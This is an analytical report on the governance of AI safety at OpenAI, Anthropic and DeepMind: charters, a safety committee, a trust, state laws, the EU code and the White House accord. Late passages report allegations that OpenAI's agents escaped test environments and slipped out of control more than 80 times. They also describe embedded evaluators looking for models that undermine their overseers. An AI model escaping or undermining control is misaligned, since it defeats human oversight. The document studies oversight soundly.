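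The dispute over the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also reached the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other oversight groups. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI maintains that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if it is right, it dismissed two people who had worked on a matter that the committee was overseeing, and nothing public shows whether the committee had a say or has replied to the letter. A committee could reasonably insist on hearing from such employees before they leave, because managers could otherwise remove its sources of information without changing its powers.

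### Does the committee have enough help?

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give out grants and run its operations, and it still had no chief executive in September. *OpenAI Report Card* raised the same concern a month later, but it relied on an earlier statement by the same critics, so it adds little independent evidence.

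OpenAI does not appear to have answered the claim directly. The closest it came was before the critics' report, when Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial. Asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten what the Foundation was supposed to oversee. That may be too harsh, since the question was about research, not oversight. The Foundation would also gain little from building a second laboratory to repeat the company's tests.

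Oversight needs fewer people than research. The Diablo Canyon committee manages with three members and their consultants. Two or three analysts working for OpenAI's committee could read full test results instead of summaries, keep a list of unanswered questions and talk to safety staff between meetings. The 2024 plan relied on briefings from company leaders and "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams. The teams know the models best, but they work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

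The Foundation could fix this without new legislation or further negotiation with the attorneys general. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. The committee would probably be better off with analysts the Foundation hired itself, because borrowed employees would eventually have to return to their old bosses. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, but nine of its directors also sit on the company's board, which is again the obstacle.

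### Outlasting the teams below

The committee has outlasted much of the organization it was created to oversee. By the end of 2024, all three safety team leaders who had sat on the original committee had left those jobs. OpenAI then closed its Mission Alignment team and, according to the Financial Times, its Preparedness team. The committee, however, gained firmer powers when the company changed its legal form.

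The committee's survival is weak evidence that it protected the teams' work. OpenAI still tests its models before release, and the committee's questions probably help keep those tests thorough. But the committee has no public record on work further from a launch, such as the long-term research that Superalignment did. There is also no public account of whether it reviewed the July 2026 merger of safety and research, or the changes to Preparedness that followed.

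The committee may even have approved of the changes. When OpenAI adopted its recommendations in September 2024, the company announced that it had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together, as a first step towards a new safety framework that the committee would approve. Directors could reasonably see their job as making sure the models are safe, not preserving a particular team.

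Even so, the way the company organizes its safety teams matters to a committee with no known staff of its own. If a merger has the head of research editing safety findings before the directors see them, the committee could keep its veto but lose the information it needs to use it. Boeing reduced that danger by having its safety organization report partly to the board's committee. The OCC's guidelines for large banks go further by giving the board control over the head of risk's job and pay.

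OpenAI's committee could ask for similar rights over the head of safety and for advance notice of any reorganization that affects the safety teams. The company had a good opportunity to introduce both in July 2026, when it began looking for a permanent head of Safety Systems, but it has not said whether the committee will be involved in the choice.

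## Can a company's charter protect safety work?

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and a board can normally change its own committees by majority vote. A rule in a company's charter is harder to remove, because the directors need shareholders to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used their charters to set who chooses the directors and what those directors must consider.

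### How a Delaware charter changes

Only the board can propose an amendment to a Delaware charter, so directors who like a clause can keep it by not proposing a change. If they do propose one, holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

A company can issue several classes of shares with different rights. If a charter amendment would harm the special rights of one class, Delaware law generally also requires that class to approve it in a separate class vote, even if its shares normally carry no vote. Whoever owns all of a small class can therefore block such an amendment even if every other shareholder supports it. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust each own such a class.

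A public benefit purpose has less protection. Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed approval from the holders of two-thirds of its voting shares to become an ordinary company. Delaware then reduced this to a simple majority, although a charter can still require more.

The purpose is also hard to enforce. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance it against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue over that balance, though shares worth $2 million are enough if the company is listed. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each when it listed in November (Anthropic, 2026), so about 24,000 shares would have met the test, which a pension fund could easily hold. OpenAI has not listed, so its shareholders would need 2 percent, which was worth about $10 billion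 at the valuation in its October 2025 restructuring.

People harmed by a model and safety researchers who lose their jobs cannot sue on this ground unless they own enough shares. A shareholder who sues will usually lose if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake in the decision. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

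The public benefit corporation form is more useful to directors who already want to put safety first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The price was so high that the directors could have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had distrusted Musk. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered how the sale would affect the public.

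### How a merger can erase a charter right

A class vote on amendments may not help if the company replaces its charter through a merger. In 1989 Time was taking over Warner Communications. A subsidiary of Chris-Craft Industries owned preferred shares in Warner, which were a separate class. Warner's charter required the holders of two-thirds of that class to approve any charter change that harmed them. Under the deal, Warner would merge with a subsidiary of Time, and Chris-Craft's shares would become preferred shares in Time. Chris-Craft argued that this entitled it to a class vote.

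Delaware's Court of Chancery disagreed in *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries*. It reasoned that even if the exchange left Chris-Craft worse off, the merger would cause the harm, not an amendment to the charter. Delaware law treats mergers and charter amendments as separate procedures, so a clause about one does not automatically cover the other.

The Delaware Supreme Court reached a different result in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998) because the charter was different. Avatex wanted to get rid of its preferred shares, on which it owed dividends. It set up a subsidiary, Xetava, and planned to merge into it. Avatex and its charter would disappear, and the preferred shareholders would receive ordinary shares in Xetava. But the charter gave one series of preferred shares a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The court held that those words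 preserved the vote, so the holders of two-thirds of the series had to approve the plan. Investors' lawyers now routinely use similar wording.

Whether a safety provision survives an acquisition could depend on whether the veto protecting it covers mergers as well as charter amendments. Suppose an AI company's charter requires it to have a head of safety whom only the board can dismiss. A charity holds a class of shares with a veto over amendments to that clause. A rival then buys the company and merges it into a subsidiary with a standard charter. The clause no longer applies, but the charity couldn't use its veto because nobody amended the clause. If the veto also covered mergers, the charity could refuse the deal or insist on the same clause in the new charter.

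OpenAI's nonprofit has wording close to the version that succeeded in *Avatex*. Under paragraph 7 of the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its charter or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", if this would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the nonprofit's special shares. OpenAI therefore could not cancel those rights by merging into a subsidiary, as Avatex tried to do with Xetava. OpenAI could argue that a merger does not affect the nonprofit "disproportionately" if it takes similar rights from every shareholder. But the nonprofit must also approve any sale of the company, which should cover most takeovers.

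### OpenAI's Class N shares

The nonprofit's special shares are called Class N. Under paragraph 2, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those are nonvoting and mostly belong to business partners such as Amazon and Google.

Other shareholders also have some power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the holders of two-thirds of the shares can dismiss a director, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The group worried that investors could use this power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. The danger looks small for now because the nonprofit owned 26 percent of the company after the restructuring. If every share has one vote, about nine-tenths of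 the remaining shares would have to support a dismissal that the nonprofit opposed, and the nonprofit would then choose the replacement.

Paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's approval for six kinds of action, including selling the company, making harmful charter changes, altering the company's mission or governance guidelines, and issuing new shares that would dilute the nonprofit's control of the board. The list does not cover how the company organizes its staff, so OpenAI would need the nonprofit's approval to close a safety team only if the decision fell within the safety committee's separate powers.

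The nonprofit can also give up its Class N shares, a decision paragraph 2 leaves to its board. The powers in paragraphs 2 and 7 last only while the nonprofit holds those shares, so a single decision could end both its right to appoint directors and its approval rights. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, but their legal duty is to the mission, so they could hardly give up control for nothing. More plausibly, investors might offer the nonprofit a larger financial stake in exchange for its Class N shares, and the directors might decide that more money for medical research would serve humanity better than a veto they rarely used.

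OpenAI's history is a reason not to overestimate the value of controlling a board. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which forced the board to reverse its decision. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

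Fortune described Sam Altman's dismissal as reportedly due in part to safety concerns, but *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI would treat a decision to stop a dangerous model. Still, the directors had the legal power they needed, and they lost because the staff could leave, which no charter can prevent.

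### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 of OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues. The usual balancing does not apply, so they may not consider shareholders' financial interests or anything else. Delaware law allows this because a charter can change how directors use their powers.

Suppose directors are deciding whether to delay a model for two months, which would cost $3 billion in revenue. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $3 billion against the danger. OpenAI's directors must ignore what the delay would cost investors, but they could still argue that the lost revenue would help a less careful rival take the lead, harming humanity and therefore the mission. The rule may therefore affect the reasons directors give more often than the decisions they make. It is still stronger than anything in the general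 law on public benefit corporations, and it would give a director who wanted to delay the model a good answer to colleagues worried about the share price.

The harder problem is that "safety and security" is undefined, both here and in the committee's approval right. If OpenAI proposed to cut its safety team's budget by a third, the directors could treat this as a safety issue and consider only the mission, or treat it as a spending decision and weigh the savings. The agreement applies the rule to everything the safety committee's members do in that role, so the committee could probably settle the question by taking up the cut itself, provided someone tells it about the cut.

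The nonprofit's 2024 resolution on the committee might narrow the uncertainty, but it is not public, according to Not For Private Gain. The critics also regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. OpenAI's directors can apparently consider profits when they decide whether to oppose a safety law.

It is also unclear how well the charter protects the mission-only rule itself. Paragraph 7 gives the nonprofit a veto over changes to the article that states the mission, but it does not mention the rule. If the rule is in another article, the veto over harmful charter changes might not apply either, because deleting the rule would hurt the public more than it would hurt the nonprofit as a shareholder. The deletion would still break OpenAI's agreement with California. A simple fix would be to add the rule to the list of things that need the nonprofit's approval.

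### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, has up to five members with no financial interest in the company and owns the only Class T share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its listing, explains that this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share has no economic value and does not count in general shareholder votes.

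Zinner (2026) wrote in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of seven directors and that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In October the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was vacant.

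Anthropic's founders control most other votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could become the strongest power at the company as the founders leave.

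| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The nonprofit elects all of them | The trust elects four, and the founders' share decides the other three |
| What directors consider on safety | Only the mission | The public benefit purpose, shareholders' finances and the people affected |
| Independence of the body that elects them | Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board | The trustees are separate from the board and have no financial interest in the company |
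| Who can end the arrangement | The nonprofit's board, by giving up its shares | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

OpenAI's charter therefore has the stronger rule on safety decisions, while Anthropic relies more on the independence of the people who choose the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, so the trustees may share the mission but may also be slow to oppose the founders.

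The trust has only indirect influence over day-to-day safety work. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic closed a safety team, the trustees could advise against it and, if that failed, replace the directors they elect. Replacing directors is a powerful but blunt measure, and trustees would probably save it for something worse than a reorganization. Frazier also told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to the board.

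A power to elect directors also depends on someone using it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. Filling all four would have given the trust a majority, but as of October 7 it had elected only three of the six serving directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

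### Who can override the trust?

Under Delaware's rule on class votes, other shareholders cannot normally strip the Class T share of its rights without the trust's consent. Anthropic's charter before the listing followed the same principle, according to loops. Shareholders could convert the share into an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed.

But Anthropic designed the trust as an experiment, and it said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It did not say how large. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports a threshold of 85 percent of the voting power in an earlier charter, but AI Lab Watch wasn't sure Anthropic meant this mechanism. Loops suspected that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

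The listing seems to have given employees a part in this. They receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the registration that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The founders' 50.1 percent does not appear to be enough alone, and Stokel-Walker also reported that changing the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

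Requiring the employees' consent could be a useful safeguard, since many of them joined Anthropic because it promised to be careful, and they would often know before the trustees if managers had begun to neglect safety. But they also own shares and work for the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, the employees sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's trustees removed its chief executive over a safety dispute, the employees might get him reinstated.

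Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share ceases to exist or passes to another holder. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. That would leave Anthropic with the ordinary duty to balance its purpose against profit, which few people can enforce.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

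Anthropic made its best-known safety promise in its September 2023 safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, not in its charter. The original text, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's safeguards fall behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the requirement that it pause regardless of what its rivals did.

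The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had hoped its policy would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar limits, but governments had moved slowly. It also often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it thought it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards without help from governments and other companies. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Mowshowitz found the same position in the share registration, where Anthropic treats most measures to slow advanced AI development as something for the whole industry.

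These are serious reasons, and a pause by one company might achieve little. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and people outside Anthropic relied on the promise partly because keeping it would require sacrifice.

Earlier versions of the policy let the board approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object to changes but not veto them. The company had no public shareholders yet. The trust gained the right to elect four directors the same month but did not have four in place until April.

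Moving the promise into the charter would have made it harder to drop, because the shareholders would have had to vote. They might well have voted to drop it, since Anthropic's leaders wanted the change and its investors had little reason to insist on a pause that would cost them money. A charter clause would probably have delayed the decision and forced a more public argument about it. It could also have locked in thresholds that nobody knew how to measure. A charter is better suited to procedures that will still make sense in ten years, such as requiring the trust's consent to weaken the policy, than to technical limits on particular models.

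### DeepMind's attempt to win autonomy

DeepMind's founders sought legal protection after selling their company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, reportedly after agreeing to set up an ethics board, but never published the board's membership. The founders then spent several years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One version resembled a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

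The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff the month before. The newspaper also reported that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google's reason for refusing was understandable: it had spent heavily on a laboratory that lost hundreds of millions of pounds in some years.

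The founders' main difficulty was probably timing. Before the sale, they could have refused to sign unless Google gave DeepMind a charter with special shares held by independent parties. Afterwards, Google owned the company and could decide whether such shares would exist. The founders could still threaten to leave, but Google could offer them money, computing power and influence over its products.

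An independent DeepMind board might have blocked the 2023 merger of DeepMind with another Google research group, or the 2026 transfer of the responsibility team to global affairs. It might also have approved both, or made deeper cuts itself if Google had reduced DeepMind's funding. The failed talks show when a company has the most power to secure this kind of protection, but not how well the protection would have worked.

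### Could a charter guarantee a safety team?

None of these provisions guarantees that a safety team will exist or sets its size or budget. OpenAI could divide its team among other departments while keeping its Class N shares and mission-only rule, and Anthropic could halve its safety budget while keeping its trust. In both cases, directors who objected could overrule or replace the chief executive. The charters therefore give safety staff some indirect help, but it depends on directors hearing about the change and caring enough to act.

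Delaware gives companies broad freedom over what they put in their charters, so a charter could do more than state a public purpose. It could require a head of safety whom only the board can dismiss, as American guidelines do for the head of risk at large national banks. It could also reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research. Specific clauses like these would probably be easier to enforce than a public purpose. The 2 percent ownership threshold applies only to lawsuits about how directors balance competing interests, so a small shareholder could ask a court to stop a plain breach of the charter.

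The clause would need careful definitions, though. If OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team had been in the charter, managers could have met it by counting product testing as safety research, or by providing the computers only when nobody else wanted them. A shareholder can't easily check for this from outside, but an auditor who reported to the holder of the special shares could do it better.

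Founders may also hesitate to fix a number that could look wrong in five years. A clause could let the holder of the special shares approve a different figure, so the decision would not rest with managers who want to spend the money elsewhere. That holder would also need a veto over mergers, using the wording that worked in *Avatex*, or the next buyer could use a merger to remove the whole arrangement without a charter amendment.

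## Do outside mandates hold when companies or governments change course?

A company's directors and shareholders can rewrite its charter, but they can't repeal a law or cancel an agreement with a state government. A duty that comes from outside can therefore outlast a merger, a new chief executive or a share listing. But it protects only what its text covers, and the government behind it can weaken it, replace it or stop enforcing it.

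### What a mandate can fix

The imaginary AI company that moved its 60-person safety team under its head of research would face different limits under different kinds of law. If a law required a named post, as EU law does for drug safety, the company would have to keep a qualified person in charge of the work but could still merge the team. The OCC's guidelines for large national banks regulate part of the organization's structure, and a similar rule for AI would bar the head of research from overseeing the team. Britain's Licence Condition 36 regulates the process, so a nuclear operator has to justify such a change before making it. A law can also require the company to keep its published promises about the team. If a law regulates only outcomes, the company can organize its staff as it likes but is liable if a model causes harm.

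Four instruments now cover safety work at the leading AI companies, but none requires outside review of a merger like this one in advance.

| Instrument | What it mainly fixes | Legal force | What the company must do after moving its safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published promise | Binding since January 2026; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Publish a revised framework within 30 days, if the move materially changes it |
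| New York's RAISE Act | A published promise and a registered contact | Binding from January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The same, and renew its filing with the state if the registered details change |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | A process, with some division of roles | An optional way to comply with a binding law | Update its framework and send it to the EU's AI Office, if responsibilities change |
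| White House accord | An organization | Voluntary | Nothing, as long as the four layers of control still exist |

### California's and New York's laws

SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure it carries out the rest.

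If a company's framework says that its head of safety reports to the chief executive and can delay a release, the company would have to revise the framework before it could lawfully put the head of safety under the head of research. Even so, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and California could not refuse the change. A company whose framework says only that senior staff oversee the process has also described a governance practice, but it could make the same change without revising anything.

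SB 53 protects individual safety employees more than their teams. A developer cannot retaliate against staff who handle the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That would help critics who lose their jobs in a large layoff, as happened at Millstone. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter, which gives the board information that doesn't pass through the head of research.

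SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, so this part of the law would apparently not protect an employee in a dispute like Tomek Korbak's with OpenAI over METR.

New York's law copies much of California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework on the same ten subjects, but the company has to describe them "in detail". Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that identifies the company's main owners and three people officials can contact. A contact person only has to receive inquiries, which is far less than the drug industry's QPPV has to do.

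The filing could become more useful if the office asked who leads safety and who can dismiss that person. The statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and a company has to renew it whenever that information materially changes, so the company would have to tell the state if either answer changed. New York would then learn, after the fact, about reorganizations that California learns of only if the company had described its structure in its framework.

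### The EU's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following the code of practice or in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a risk management process that companies run whenever they make a major deployment decision. The process is triggered by a new or updated model, so a reorganization alone doesn't set it off.

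The code goes further than the American laws on who does the safety work. Signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The framework has to describe how the company divides responsibility for serious risks, and the company should give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information. The same commitment includes the model arrangement that separates the executive who owns a risk from the one who monitors it. When a company updates its framework, it records what changed and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

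OpenAI, a signatory, should have entered the July 2026 merger in its framework's record of changes if the framework had described who the safety teams answered to. This record, like the change log in a European drug company's master file, gives a regulator dated evidence of a reorganization but no power to prevent one. The public may see only a summary.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behavior in training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work and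 that problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure the company acts on them.

This is close to the three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added. Of the four instruments, the accord covers how a company should organize its safety work in the most detail, but it is the only one with no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does leave open the possibility that the measures could become law.

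*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

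The accord could make the biggest difference at SpaceX, because Musk's position that safety at xAI was everyone's job would not satisfy a commitment to form a team. But the terms do not appear to set the team's size, its budget or who its leader reports to. A company could meet the December deadline by renaming an existing group, or by assigning five people to check the controls of their own boss, the head of research. The accord also does not prohibit companies from reorganizing the team after the deadline.

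### Why enforceable promises may shrink

SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks but lets them decide most of what those frameworks contain. A company that promises more therefore takes a bigger legal risk, and a careful lawyer would advise it to leave out anything it might not always manage to do.

Not For Private Gain believes that this has happened at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its older Preparedness Framework. The critics called the new document "watered-down" and compared the two:

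| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to the critics |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of danger | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | Work with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the threats, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Does not give the group this responsibility |
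| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly covers models released outside |

OpenAI's explanation is that the new document exists to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework stayed in effect alongside it. On this view, OpenAI withdrew no promise and only separated what the law requires from what it chooses to do in addition. A company could reasonably want an ambitious internal policy that it can revise as it learns, without risking a fine each time it falls short.

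Earlier in 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. The claim gave OpenAI a reason to word its next document more cautiously, though there is no public evidence that this was its motive.

The difference over the Safety Advisory Group matters most for a reorganization. If the enforceable document does not assign the group its role, OpenAI could dissolve or move the group without violating that document, and perhaps without having to publish a change. The group would then depend on the framework, which the company can revise more freely.

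SB 53 limits this problem by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could therefore violate the law if it kept publishing the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, but it could still rewrite the framework. Legislators could do more by requiring every framework to include a minimum set of details, such as who can delay a release and who can dismiss that person, so that companies would gain nothing by leaving those details out.

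### California's supervision of OpenAI

OpenAI also answers to California under the 2025 restructuring agreements. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires members of one of the nonprofit's board committees to be available to meet state officials twice a year, and senior people from the business to be available every quarter. Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a serious loss of its special shareholder rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense, so the state doesn't have to rely on its own staff to understand a complicated deal.

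The agreement has no end date and, under paragraph 27, ends only if both sides consent in writing. It could outlast several attorneys general, although each new one will decide how closely to read what OpenAI sends.

However, these are mostly rights to be informed. If the attorney general objected to a sale, the state would have three weeks' notice to negotiate or go to court, but it could not veto the sale. The agreement also does not require notice of changes to the safety staff. Paragraph 11 covers material changes to the SSC's authority, and OpenAI's merger of safety and research did not change that authority. Officials could have asked about the merger at their next quarterly meeting if they had read about it in the news.

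In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these claims.

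Before Bonta sued, OpenAI had called the attack a potential "warning shot" and announced in August that it would add safeguards, revise the Preparedness Framework and slow its training in the meantime. This doesn't settle the main question in the case, which is whether OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading.

Bonta based the suit on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which cover any company, rather than on the restructuring agreement. These laws mainly regulate outcomes, and they let the state seek penalties and a court order after harm has occurred, however the company had organized its safety teams.

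The complaint also suggests that a right to meetings can be of little use when the two sides are in conflict. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the allegation is correct, the state could not get a complete list of incidents even by subpoena, so it probably would not have got one by asking at a quarterly meeting. A company might have good reasons to withhold some details, since a full description of how models broke out could help attackers.

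### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Companies can also give outsiders access without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the people who control them. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

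Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes the conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's time. OpenAI also approves the staff who come, decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

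Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. None can read OpenAI's internal chat, and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Huo also reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that Korbak called Altman's earlier promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly drop. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

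The critics are right that an embedded assessor sees less than an employee. An assessor who can talk only to approved people is unlikely to hear that a safety team has lost half its budget. Still, an assessor who works in the building for months should learn far more than one who receives a finished model, and no law required OpenAI to agree to this. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He found OpenAI's claim that the program fulfills its commitments under the White House accord plausible.

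The most valuable term may be that Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can bring the committee any disputes over access. For at least a few weeks, the committee will have a source that the head of research cannot edit, reassign or dismiss.

But the assessors can't delay a release, and their agreements expire. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not settled its details. OpenAI could decline to continue after an embarrassing report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such programs might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The assessors also have not agreed to examine how OpenAI organizes its safety staff, so they supplement an internal safety function but do not protect it.

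### When governments change their minds

A mandate can lose a useful provision before it takes effect. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, which was the closest either New York's or California's law came to requiring a named post. The governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the earlier text. It brought New York's law closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also replaced the requirement to designate personnel with California's phrase about internal governance practices.

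The final version added some protection against neglect. It creates an office that can write rules, and developers fund it through fees. A legislature that wanted to weaken enforcement could not do so quietly by cutting a line in the state budget, though it could still repeal the law.

SB 53 is more exposed to federal decisions. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override the law with a statute that might set no rules for how companies organize safety work.

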